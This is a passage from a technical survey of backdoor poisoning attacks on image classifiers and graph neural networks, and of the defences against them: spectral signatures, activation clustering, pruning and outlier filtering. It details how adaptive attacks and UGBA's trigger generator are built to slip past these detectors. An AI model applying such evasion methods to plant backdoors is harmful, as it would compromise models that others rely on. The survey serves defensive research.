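2. find the direction v in which the results vary most;
3. give each picture the score ((R − R̄) · v)², where R is its representation and R̄ is the average;
4. remove the pictures with the highest scores.

After doing this for every class, they train a new network on what remains.

Suppose the network represents each picture with only two numbers. Four clean pictures are at (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a poisoned one is at (10, 0). The average is (2, 0), and the direction of greatest variation is horizontal. Each picture's score is its squared distance from the average in that direction, so the clean pictures score 4, 4, 1 and 9, and the poisoned one scores 64.

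The defender needs no clean data. The dataset's class labels are enough, even though some are false, because the method uses them only to group pictures. But the defender must set an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class, since any class could be the target. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 pictures, it removes 3,750 pictures, at least 3,500 of them clean.

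Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the two groups are far enough apart. It is sufficient that

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the μs are the two groups' average representations, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. At a share of 10%, the averages must be at least 7.7σ apart, and at 1% they must be 24.5σ apart. So the guarantee is harder to meet when poisoned pictures are rarer. Tran and colleagues made no effort to find the smallest possible constant, so the method may work at shorter distances too.

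The triggers were a single pixel, a small X or a small L, and 250 or 500 poisoned pictures were added to one CIFAR-10 class. With 500, the filter left at most 7 poisoned pictures on the main network. With 250, it usually left none or a handful, but in the worst case it left 57. In that case, the ASR still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, close to the 1.2% of a network trained without triggers. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%.

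The same calculation failed on raw pixels. Tran and colleagues argue that training makes the poisoned images stand out, because the trigger is such a strong clue to the label that the network amplifies it. They did not test blended triggers.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) soon gave a counterexample, an attack whose training pictures have neither a visible trigger nor a wrong label. Each pair of classes had 100 poisoned pictures. The filter was given the class to search and could flag 135 pictures, but it found none of the poisoned ones for most pairs and only about half in the best case.

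### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts by observing that the network gives clean and poisoned pictures the same label for different reasons. It recognises a real speed-limit sign by its features. It also labels a stop sign with a Post-it note as a speed-limit sign because of the note, although it still detects the features of a stop sign.

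A defender can train a network on the suspect data, record its last hidden layer's activations for every training picture, and sort them by label. The defender then compresses each picture's activations to ten numbers and splits each class into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. This method needs no trusted data and, unlike spectral signatures, can make the split without an estimate of how many pictures are poisoned.

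But k-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Group size is one clue. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poisoned pictures usually split 85 to 15. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspicious group and see how it classified that group's pictures. In the single-digit classes tested this way, the new network classified 90% to 98% of the poisoned pictures as their original digit and almost none as the attacker's label.

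On MNIST, with a small pattern in the corner and 10% of each class poisoned, activation clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, even though the images are simple white digits on a black background. Raw-pixel clustering reached 90.8% when a third of each class was poisoned. On traffic signs with a Post-it-like patch, activation clustering made no mistakes.

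These experiments used only patches and poisoned at least 10% of the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that the two groups separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues had filtered single-pixel triggers from the same dataset, so one of these methods can detect a trigger that the other misses.

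### Do poisoned pictures have to form a separate group?

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" for an attacker who controls only the data, but *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents one. The assumption in the title is that clean and poisoned pictures form separate groups in the network's internal representation.

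They first compared existing attacks on CIFAR-10, with only 150 of the 50,000 pictures poisoned. Besides the two detectors above, they ran SCAn and SPECTRE, two newer detectors that also look for a separate group inside the network. The table shows the share of poisoned pictures each detector removed. They designed the "adaptive" attacks themselves. The sample-specific noise is the invisible attack by Li, Li and colleagues, which hides a message in each picture.

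| Detector | Stamp | Blend | Sample-specific noise | Adaptive stamp | Adaptive blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 63.5% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 91.8% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% | 6.9% |

All four detectors found nearly every stamped picture, but two of them found none of the pictures with the plain blend, which isn't designed to hide inside the network. Spectral signatures removed about half of the blended pictures and 4.4% of the clean ones, and retraining then lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 89.0% to 58.6%. This is not very surprising, since 50 blended pictures were enough for an ASR of 69.7% in a separate test. SPECTRE found nearly all of the blended pictures and reduced the ASR to 5.7%, while removing only 0.2% of the clean pictures.

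The two methods from 2018, whose inventors had tested them only on small patches, were much weaker against blending. The low number of poisoned pictures may also have hurt them, but it can't be the whole explanation, since both methods found the stamp with just as few.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the separate group forms because the network learns the trigger as a shortcut, and the trigger's signal then overwhelms everything else in the picture. Their adaptive attacks use poisoned data that make the network rely less on the trigger alone, so poisoned pictures mix with clean ones. They measured the mixing with the silhouette score, which is near 0 if two groups overlap and near 1 if they are far apart. The score fell from 0.47 to 0.09 for the stamp and from 0.26 to 0.11 for the blend.

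This came with a lower ASR for the adaptive blend, 76.5% instead of 89.0%, but filtering the data with SPECTRE only reduced it to 69.0%. Filtering reduced the adaptive stamp's ASR slightly, from 97.5% to 94.8%.

Qi and colleagues disproved the assumption that poisoned pictures always form a separate group, but neither attack made them indistinguishable from clean ones. With around 1,000 poisoned pictures, the detectors started to find them again, because a pattern that common leaves a strong trace whatever the attacker does. Even with 150, the poisoned and clean pictures still differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which were poisoned to look for the best dividing line. A real defender doesn't have that knowledge, but a better detector might find the same difference without it.

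*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that no one can detect poisoned data without assuming something about the data or the attack. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to break it. The frequency detector, for example, assumes sharp edges, so an attacker can try to avoid them.

### Recent results

Newer measurements support part of this account. Tajalli and colleagues trained networks on stamped and blended data from four datasets and computed the same kind of score. With 5% of the data poisoned, when both attacks almost always succeed, their silhouette scores could still be very different:

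| Dataset | Stamp | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.507 | 0.473 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.511 | 0.435 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.295 | 0.339 |
| Imagenette | 0.588 | 0.022 |

On Imagenette, images poisoned with the plain blend formed practically no separate group. But a second measure, which compares the distributions of clean and poisoned representations, was nearly as high for the blend (1.60) as for the stamp (1.78). The representations of the blended images still differed from the clean ones, but a search for two compact clusters would miss the difference.

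The adaptive attacks were less dependable than the original results suggest. In tests by Tajalli and colleagues with 0.3% of the data poisoned, the adaptive stamp had an ASR of 92.2% on CIFAR-10 but less than 3% on the other three datasets. The adaptive blend did better, with 54.4% on Imagenette and more than 80% on the other three. A failed backdoor leaves few traces, so a low detection score is weak evidence of stealth unless the attack also worked.

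Some recent detectors judge the finished model instead of individual pictures. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports how often three existing ones identified backdoored models trained on Tiny-ImageNet:

| Detector | Clean models wrongly flagged | Stamp detected | Blend detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 32% | 24% | 100% |
| BTI-DBF-2 | 18% | 10% | 78% |
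| Neural Cleanse | 90% | 100% | 86% |

Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, flagged every model with a stamped trigger, but it also flagged nine out of ten clean models, so a flag from it is almost no evidence of a backdoor. BTI-DBF detected every model with a blended trigger but flagged stamped models less often than clean ones. Poisoned data made up 10% of the training data for blended models and 1% for stamped models, which may explain some of the difference. These results are much worse than the near-perfect ones from 2018, though the task is different. The paper's own detector, MMBD-CSO, reportedly stayed accurate in a further test with blend ratios of up to 0.8.

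Other researchers still try to find the individual poisoned pictures. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) presents a method that needs no clean dataset. It trains a deliberately simple network, which learns the trigger more easily than the real classes, and takes the 20 pictures in each class that the network classifies most confidently. It then looks for pixels that strongly influence the network but vary little across those 20 pictures, since a fixed trigger adds the same pattern in the same place. If adding the pattern it finds to pictures from other classes changes their predicted labels, the method trains a second small network to find every picture that contains the pattern.

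Fainter triggers are harder to detect from pixel variance, because blending in a trigger at opacity α multiplies a pixel's variance by (1 − α)². An opaque stamp reduces the variance to zero, while a blend at α = 0.2 leaves 64% of it and a blend at α = 0.1 leaves 81%. The method also assumes a small pattern, so a faint trigger spread over the whole image should be the hardest for it to detect.

*RPP* (2026) offers certified detection, meaning a mathematical guarantee under stated conditions. It applies this guarantee to a stamped chessboard pattern and a Hello Kitty image blended at 0.2, for triggers that change a picture by an L2 distance of at least 0.8. The strength of the guarantee depends mainly on the size of the change and the share of poisoned data. The pattern itself hardly affects it, and whether a person would notice the pattern has no effect.

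An attack can be invisible to people without being undetectable, and vice versa. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, BppAttack changed no pixel value by more than about 5 out of 255, while the stamp's largest change was about 214. Yet inside the network, BppAttack's poisoned images separated from the clean ones slightly more clearly than the stamp's did, with silhouette scores of 0.527 and 0.511. By contrast, Qi and colleagues concede that the adaptive stamp's patches may be easier to see, but three of their four detectors found none of them.

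## How graph attacks attach new nodes as triggers

In a node-injection attack, the attacker creates new nodes, links them to the victim node and relies on message passing to bring their features into the victim's classification. The victim keeps its own features, whereas stamping or blending a trigger into an image changes the image that the model classifies.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* that attaching new nodes suits what real attackers can do. An attacker on a social network doesn't control other people's accounts, so changing their features or the links between them is impractical. Opening a few fake accounts and connecting them to a user is much easier. False labels can also be easy to plant, because platforms get many of their labels for malicious accounts from user reports.

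### What the attacker knows and may change

In the standard tests, the attacker can read the training graph, including its features, links and known labels. The attacker can attach a few new nodes to each of a limited number of existing nodes, called victims, and give those victims the target label. After the owner trains a model, the attacker can attach more new nodes to other victims. The attacker doesn't know which kind of graph neural network the owner will use and can't control the training. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, Pan and Chen (2026) call this a gray-box attack because the attacker sees the data but not the model.

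This attacker knows more than the one who blended glasses into face pictures without seeing the rest of the dataset. Full access to the data is realistic for a public citation network, but a lot to assume for a bank's payment records. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that needs only a sample of the training data.

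### One attack from start to finish

Dai and colleagues' test on PubMed shows the whole procedure. PubMed has 19,717 papers in three classes. They randomly set aside 20% of the papers, half of them as future victims and half for measuring clean accuracy. The remaining papers, almost 15,800, form the training graph. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses 40 victims among the training papers that have no label.
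2. For each victim, the attacker creates three trigger nodes, 120 in all, and decides their features and the links among them.
3. The attacker links each group of trigger nodes to its victim.
4. The attacker gives all 40 victims the target label.
5. The owner trains a graph neural network on the enlarged graph.
6. The attacker creates trigger nodes in the same way for the victims that Dai and colleagues set aside, and links them.

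Only these last victims count towards the attack success rate (ASR). The training victims had no labels before the attack, so the attacker adds false labels without overwriting true ones.

An example shows how much a trigger can contribute to the graph convolution. Suppose a victim has two links of its own. The attacker adds three trigger nodes, all linked to each other, and links one of them, T, to the victim. The victim and T are now each linked to three nodes, so counting the node itself, both have d = 4. T's features therefore enter the victim's sum with weight 1/sqrt(4 × 4), or 0.25, the same weight as the victim's own features. The other two trigger nodes aren't linked to the victim, but the standard network applies the convolution twice, so their features reach the victim through T.

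T has less effect on a well-connected victim. If the victim has 98 links of its own, T's weight falls to 1/sqrt(100 × 4), or 0.05, and T's features are combined with those of 98 other neighbours.

Attacks conventionally attach three trigger nodes to each victim, but fewer can work. Dai and colleagues varied the number for their own attack on OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 computer-science papers. One trigger node gave an ASR of 83.0%, two gave 98.9%, and more brought no further gain. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that on PubMed, two common attacks tend to produce trigger nodes with no links among them, so only one of the three interacts with the victim.

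### SBA: the same random trigger for every victim

The earliest of the main designs is the subgraph-based attack (SBA), which Zhang, Jia and colleagues built for models that classify whole graphs in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020). Their version picked some of a graph's existing nodes at random and replaced the links among them with a fixed pattern, without adding any nodes.

The trigger pattern in this first attack came from the Erdős–Rényi model, which links each pair of nodes independently with the same probability. With three nodes and a probability of one half, all three links are present one time in eight, and none are present one time in eight. The researchers rejected a pattern with every link present because a defender could search for it, but they still wanted the trigger to be rare in clean graphs so that the model would associate it with the target label. Erdős–Rényi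 patterns worked better than patterns from two other models that produce more natural-looking graphs, so resembling clean data was a disadvantage for a trigger in this attack.

Dai and colleagues adapted SBA to node injection as a baseline for their own attack, and their published code has a separate script for it. The attacker generates one small random subgraph and attaches a copy to every victim. In SBA-Samp, the attacker takes the trigger nodes' features from randomly chosen nodes in the training graph. In SBA-Gen, the attacker draws them from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of real nodes' features. Neither version requires training, so the attacker needs almost no computation.

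### GTA: a trigger for each victim

*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) presented the graph trojaning attack, or GTA, which replaced the fixed trigger with a generator, a small neural network that produces a different trigger for each input. The setting is also different, as the attacker plants the backdoor in a pre-trained network and releases it for others to use. The trigger replaces an existing part of the graph, so this version doesn't add nodes either.

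Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two simpler attacks that optimise one trigger and use it everywhere. On a network of 5,664 Bitcoin transactions, GTA had an ASR of 89.7%, against 68.6% and 52.1% for the simpler attacks. On a network of Facebook pages, GTA had an ASR of 69.1%, against 59.6% and 42.6%. Tailoring the trigger helped considerably. These rates cover all the nodes close enough for the trigger to influence, so they are not comparable with those from PubMed. Xi and colleagues suggest that GTA was weaker on Facebook because the features there can only be 0 or 1, which gives the generator fewer options.

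In the node-injection version that Dai and colleagues tested, the attacker picks victims at random and trains the trigger generator only to make the attack succeed, so the training doesn't reward triggers that look ordinary.

### Training a generator against a stand-in

Dai and colleagues describe the generator for their own attack in detail. It takes in the victim's feature vector x and computes

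h = MLP(x)

X = W_f · h

A = W_a · h

MLP is a plain neural network without message passing, and W_f and W_a are weight matrices. X contains the trigger nodes' features, and A is a table of the links among them, whose entries the attacker rounds to 0 or 1. On PubMed, the generator takes 500 numbers and outputs 1,500 feature values and a 3 by 3 table.

To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how a network trained on the poisoned graph would respond to the triggers. But the owner hasn't trained that network yet, and the attacker doesn't know its design. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate model, usually a two-layer graph convolutional network.

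The surrogate and the generator depend on each other. The surrogate learns from a graph that contains the triggers, and the best triggers depend on what the surrogate has learned. So the attacker alternates between them. Dai and colleagues train the surrogate on the poisoned graph for five steps and then adjust the generator once, repeating this until the results settle. The generator's aim is to minimise

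Σ −log p

where p is the probability that the surrogate gives to the target label for a node with its trigger attached. A node with p = 0.1 adds 2.30 to the sum, while a node with p = 0.9 adds only 0.11. The sum covers every node in the training graph and not just the 40 victims, which prepares the generator for victims it has never seen.

Triggers made with one surrogate network also work on networks of other designs. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* tested GTA on PubMed, always with a graph convolutional network as the surrogate. GTA had an ASR of 88.8% on a graph convolutional network, 89.0% on GraphSAGE and 86.4% on GAT. The three designs combine neighbours' features differently, but all use message passing, which probably explains why the triggers transfer so well.

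The attack takes little computing time. On OGB-arxiv, Dai and colleagues trained a generator in about 40 seconds on a single GPU, and attacking a new victim then took about two milliseconds.

### Cutting links between dissimilar nodes

Links in real graphs mostly join similar nodes. For example, a paper on neural networks cites other papers with much the same vocabulary. Neither SBA nor GTA accounts for this, so Dai and colleagues built a simple defence called Prune, which removes the 10% of links whose two nodes have the least similar features, measured by cosine similarity.

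Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of two vectors' corresponding entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), it is 2/(sqrt(2) × sqrt(3)), or about 0.82. It is 0 for (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which have no nonzero entries in the same position. In a stricter variant, Prune+LD, the defender also discards the labels of the nodes at the ends of the removed links, since some of those labels may be false.

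With 2,400 victims on OGB-arxiv, pruning reduced GTA's ASR from 94.8% to 1.4%. Pruning cuts the links that carry a trigger's influence, so the defender doesn't need to recognise the trigger. But most of the links it cuts are harmless. On a graph with 30,000 links, Prune removes 3,000, while 40 triggers of three nodes each add at most 160. Pruning a clean graph lowered accuracy by more than three percentage points on three of the four datasets, for example from 83.1% to 79.7% on Cora. Dai and colleagues call the effect on accuracy negligible, which is true only for PubMed.

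Later tests of pruning against GTA produced mixed results. On PubMed, pruning reduced the ASR from 97.4% to 21.9% in Pan and Chen's test, but only from 94.5% to 74.4% in Yang and colleagues' test. Yang and colleagues pruned the training graph but left the test-time triggers attached, so the network must still have learned the backdoor from the pruned graph. The same procedure reduced the ASR to zero on OGB-arxiv and on Flickr, a graph of 89,250 photographs.

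### UGBA: fewer victims and more similar triggers

Dai and colleagues' own attack, the unnoticeable graph backdoor attack (UGBA), keeps the generator but changes how the attacker chooses victims and what the generator must achieve.

The choice of victims matters because a large graph contains so much clean data that a few poisoned nodes have little effect. Dai and colleagues measured this for the older attacks on OGB-arxiv, with GraphSAGE as the owner's network:

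| Victims in training | ASR of SBA-Samp | ASR of SBA-Gen | ASR of GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 400 | 10.8% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| 800 | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

Attaching three trigger nodes to each of 2,400 victims adds 7,200 nodes to the graph, and each one gives a defender another chance to notice the attack. Dai and colleagues suspected that random selection wastes many of these trigger nodes on victims that are near-duplicates of each other.

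In UGBA, the attacker first trains a graph network on the real labels and records its internal representation of each unlabelled node. For every class except the target class, the attacker sorts these representations into clusters with k-means. Each node then gets a score:

m = distance from the centre of its cluster + λ × number of links

The attacker wants typical nodes, which lie near the centre, because a trigger that works on them should also work on similar nodes. The penalty for links is there because a false label on a well-connected node also disturbs the classification of its neighbours, and the owner might notice the loss of accuracy. If λ is 0.01, a node 0.5 from the centre with 60 links scores 1.1, and a node 0.8 from the centre with 3 links scores 0.83, so the second is the better victim. (The paper says that the attacker takes the nodes with the highest scores, but this would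 select untypical, well-connected nodes and contradict its own explanation.)

On OGB-arxiv with GraphSAGE, UGBA reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 91.0% with 160 victims, while GTA reached 82.7% with 800. When Dai and colleagues chose UGBA's victims at random instead, the attack succeeded less often and its results varied more between runs. On PubMed, UGBA reached 96.3%, compared with 55.1% for GBAST, an older attack that prioritizes well-connected and central victims. The choice of victims may not explain the whole gap.

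UGBA's other change is meant to defeat pruning. Each link inside a trigger, and the link between the trigger and its victim, should join nodes whose cosine similarity is at least a threshold T. During training, the generator receives a penalty for each link that falls short:

penalty = max(0, T − similarity)

If T is 0.5, a link with a similarity of 0.3 has a penalty of 0.2, and a link with a similarity of 0.7 has none. The generator now minimises the sum of −log p plus β times the penalties, where β sets the weight of similarity relative to success. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, so the generator can still make the features arbitrarily large.

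For PubMed, Dai and colleagues set T to 0.5, while Prune removed links with a similarity below about 0.2, so a trigger that meets the requirement is well above the pruning threshold. On OGB-arxiv, where linked papers are more alike, both values were about 0.8. Pruning barely affected UGBA on either dataset, and its ASR was still 92.9% on PubMed and 93.1% on OGB-arxiv.

### Success rates without a defence

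Dai and colleagues ran all four attacks under the same conditions, with three trigger nodes per victim. They used 10 victims on Cora, 40 on PubMed, 80 on Flickr and 160 on OGB-arxiv. The table shows each attack's ASR without a defence, averaged over the three kinds of network.

| Attack | Trigger features | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | Copied from clean nodes | 34.9% | 30.4% | 0% | 0.7% |
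| SBA-Gen | Drawn to match clean nodes' mean and variance | 42.5% | 32.0% | 0% | 11.3% |
| GTA | Generated without limits | 90.3% | 86.6% | 88.6% | 75.0% |
| UGBA | Generated to be similar to the victim's | 97.0% | 92.3% | 97.4% | 96.6% |

The exact figures are a little uncertain. Dai and colleagues also list PubMed results for each network, and these average 92.2% for GTA and 97.4% for UGBA, five or six points higher than in their summary. In newer tests with 160 victims on PubMed, Pan and Chen obtained 97.4% for GTA and 99.5% for UGBA.

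SBA-Samp, which takes its trigger features directly from clean nodes, is the weakest attack on every dataset, and it may be even weaker than it looks on PubMed. After Prune+LD, SBA-Samp, SBA-Gen and GTA all had an ASR of about 22%, which suggests that the network would assign roughly that share of the test nodes to the target label even without a trigger. If so, SBA-Samp's trigger added less than ten percentage points.

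*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* offers the explanation that a network memorises a trigger more easily if the trigger is an outlier. An unconstrained generator will therefore tend to produce unusual features, while SBA's features are harder for the network to memorise. The table is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because SBA differs from GTA in other ways too. It uses the same trigger for every victim and doesn't train it to be effective.

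SBA can also reach much higher ASRs than these. It reached 75.5% and 85.9% on OGB-arxiv with 2,400 victims, and Yang and colleagues report 90.0% on Flickr with 160 victims. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* reports 0% for the same dataset and number of victims. Yang and colleagues tuned each attack to perform well before testing any defences, which may account for some of the difference.

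## How well outlier filters find injected nodes

UGBA survives pruning, which examines links, because each trigger node's feature vector points in much the same direction as its victim's. An outlier filter examines the nodes themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a filter called DOMINANT would find the trigger nodes of SBA, GTA and UGBA. DOMINANT is a general-purpose detector of unusual nodes, introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Attributed Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2019).

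### How DOMINANT scores a node

DOMINANT is an autoencoder for graphs. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2021) describes it, a single encoder made of graph convolutions turns each node into a short code. One decoder then rebuilds the node's features from the codes, and another rebuilds its links. *Revisiting Graph Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2023) writes this as

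Z = Encoder(X, A)

X̂ = Decoder(Z)

Â = σ(Z · Zᵀ)

X is the table of features, A is the table of links and Z contains the codes. X̂ and Â are the rebuilt versions of X and A, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The link decoder estimates the probability that two nodes are linked by taking the dot product of their codes and applying the sigmoid function σ. For codes (2, 1) and (1, 1), the dot product is 3 and the estimated probability is 0.95. For (2, 1) and (−1, 0), the dot product is −2 and the probability is 0.12. If the second pair is in fact linked, the estimate is off by 0.88, which adds to the error of both nodes.

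The anomaly score of node i combines its two errors:

score = ‖x̂_i − x_i‖ + α‖â_i − a_i‖

Here x_i is the node's feature vector, a_i is its row in the table of links, and α sets how much the links count.

Ordinary nodes tend to be consistent with their neighbours, which makes them easier for an autoencoder to rebuild. A trigger node can be harder to rebuild because it is inconsistent with its neighbours or because its features are unusually large. Suppose a victim has the features (1, 0, 1) and its trigger node has (10, 0, 10). Their cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible, so pruning would never cut the link between them. But if the autoencoder has learned that values are usually around 1 and rebuilds the trigger node as (1, 0, 1), the result is a distance of 12.7 from the original. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is UGBA's weakness, because its generator produces large features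 to make the attack stronger.

DOMINANT is only moderately good at detecting anomalies on standard benchmarks. *Deep Graph Anomaly Detection* (2024), a survey, lists its AUROC as 0.815 on Cora and 0.808 on PubMed, while the best detector in the same comparison reached 0.913 and 0.967. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal node, so DOMINANT misranks almost one in five such pairs. If DOMINANT finds every trigger node, the triggers are probably much more extreme than the anomalies in those benchmarks.

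It is also hard to run on large graphs. Â has an entry for every pair of nodes, so, as Pan, Chen and colleagues point out, the computing resources needed grow with the square of the number of nodes. The training part of OGB-arxiv has about 137,000 nodes once the attacker has added triggers, so the full table would have almost 19 billion entries and take about 75 gigabytes at four bytes each. In practice, a defender would have to process such a graph in pieces.

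### The original experiment

Zhang and colleagues used DOMINANT to delete the 3% of training nodes with the largest errors, and applied the same cut-off to the test nodes and their triggers. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) without and with the filter, averaged over five runs of each of three kinds of graph neural network.

| Dataset | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
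| Cora | 35.2% → 34.7% | 45.3% → 44.1% | 91.6% → 0% | 95.1% → 0% |
| PubMed | 33.8% → 33.3% | 34.4% → 33.5% | 88.1% → 0% | 92.5% → 0% |
| Flickr | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 88.6% → 0% | 94.9% → 0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 36.0% → 35.0% | 43.4% → 42.3% | 92.5% → 0% | 98.2% → 0% |

The filter completely stopped the two attacks that generate their trigger features. It lowered the ASR of SBA, which copies or imitates the features of clean nodes, by at most 1.2 percentage points. (Flickr says nothing about SBA, which never worked there.)

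Zhang and colleagues also plotted the features of clean nodes and trigger nodes on PubMed. They used principal component analysis to reduce each node's 500 features to the two directions in which the data vary most. The trigger nodes of GTA and UGBA are far from the cloud of clean nodes. This reduction can't move points farther apart, so the gap must also exist in the full set of features. The plots cover one dataset and leave out the links between nodes, but they suggest that the features alone would be enough to find these triggers.

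The table shows a surprisingly low ASR for GTA and UGBA on PubMed, exactly 0% on all three kinds of network with no variation between runs. The pruning results suggested that, even without triggers, a network would probably assign about 22% of the PubMed test nodes to the target class. Excluding victims that really belong to that class would lower the figure, but a network with 85% accuracy would still assign some of the others to it by mistake.

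Zhang and colleagues probably got zeros because they counted an attack as failed whenever the filter removed the trigger, whatever class the network would have chosen for the victim. If so, the zeros measure detection fairly directly, since they mean that no trigger got past the filter at test time.

### What a 3% cut removes

On all four graphs, a filter that removes 3% of the nodes removes more than the attacker added. On PubMed, 40 triggers of three nodes each bring the training graph from about 15,774 nodes to about 15,894, and the filter removes about 477 of them. Even if these include all 120 trigger nodes, the other 357, about three quarters of the total, are not triggers. If the filter also removes the 40 victim nodes, which have false labels, two thirds of the removed nodes are still clean.

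The same calculation for the other graphs, with the numbers of victims that Zhang and colleagues used, gives:

| Dataset | Victims | Trigger nodes | Nodes removed by a 3% cut | Share that are not trigger nodes, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 30 | 66 | 55% |
| PubMed | 40 | 120 | 477 | 75% |
| Flickr | 160 | 480 | 2,156 | 78% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 1,695 | 4,115 | 59% |

This loss hardly lowers clean accuracy, which on PubMed under GTA was 84.9% without the filter and 84.7% with it. The 357 nodes are only 2.3% of the real training nodes, and most of them have no label, because the tests use labels for only about a tenth of the nodes. False alarms are more serious when the model is in use. In a payment network, each one could be an honest customer whose account the system ignores or blocks.

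With a perfect ranking, the defender could remove just 0.8% of the PubMed nodes and lose no clean ones. But the defender doesn't know how many trigger nodes there are, and real rankings are imperfect. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of different cuts on PubMed, using the suspicion score from their own defence, PRAETORIAN, instead of DOMINANT's. These are averages over several attacks:

| Share of nodes selected | Trigger nodes found | Selected trigger candidates that were trigger nodes |
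|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.3% | 35.2% |
| 3% | 94.5% | 12.3% |
| 5% | 96.8% | 7.6% |
| 15% | 98.9% | 2.5% |

Raising the cutoff from 1% to 15% caught most of the trigger nodes missed at 1%, but about 39 of every 40 candidates at 15% were false alarms. A fixed percentage cutoff is therefore a crude way to use an anomaly score, even when the score is good.

### Two tests from 2026

Two later papers used the same kind of filter as a baseline for their own defences, but neither fully reproduced the zero ASRs. The table shows the ASR without and with outlier filtering.

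| Attack | Dataset | Yang and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | Cora | 97.87% → 98.49% | 99.78% → 59.56% |
| GTA | PubMed | 94.45% → 94.85% | 97.40% → 40.00% |
| GTA | Flickr | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| GTA | OGB-arxiv | 93.68% → 0% | 92.72% → 0% |
| UGBA | Cora | 94.13% → 57.42% | 99.63% → 0% |
| UGBA | PubMed | 91.78% → 52.33% | 99.52% → 23.45% |
| UGBA | Flickr | 99.96% → 0% | 98.83% → 0% |
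| UGBA | OGB-arxiv | 99.03% → 1.72% | 99.14% → 0.04% |

The filter worked as well on the two large graphs as in the original experiment, but it often failed on the two small ones. In Yang and colleagues' test, it did nothing to stop GTA on PubMed and lowered clean accuracy from 82.1% to 78.9%.

Not all of these figures mean that the filter failed. Pan and colleagues report 23.45% for UGBA on PubMed, which is close to the share of nodes that a network may assign to the target class without any trigger, so the filter could have stopped that attack completely. It can't have done so for GTA on Cora, where 59.56% is far more than one of seven classes would normally receive.

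Imitating clean nodes didn't always protect SBA as well as it did in the original experiment. Yang and colleagues found that filtering reduced SBA's ASR from 47.3% to 24.2% on OGB-arxiv and from 28.6% to 18.0% on PubMed, but only from 90.0% to 88.1% on Flickr.

### Were the test nodes filtered too?

Yang and colleagues filtered only the training graph, as they did when they tested pruning, and this is the clearest difference in procedure. They acknowledge that outlier detection could also screen nodes at test time. They used the same numbers of victims as the original experiment (10 on Cora, 40 on PubMed, 160 on Flickr and 565 on OGB-arxiv), so victim numbers can't explain why their results differ from the zeros.

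Filtering only the training graph leaves the test triggers in place, and they may work even if the filter found every trigger node in training. In the earlier graph convolution example, a trigger node and its victim both had a weight of 0.25 in the victim's sum. If the trigger node's values are 20 times as large as the victim's, they will dominate that sum in any network that uses this convolution, even one that was never trained on such triggers. The attacker then only needs features that point towards the target class.

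An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this explanation. They removed the trigger nodes and victims that PRAETORIAN had identified, then retrained the network normally. PRAETORIAN finds over 90% of both on average, but the mean ASR over four attacks was still 62.4% on Cora, 70.4% on PubMed and 65.5% on OGB-arxiv. The poisoned nodes it missed may explain some of this, especially on OGB-arxiv, where missing a tenth of the 565 victims would leave more than 50. But in their main test on Cora, PRAETORIAN found all of UGBA's victims and trigger nodes, so missed nodes could explain much less of a high ASR for that attack.

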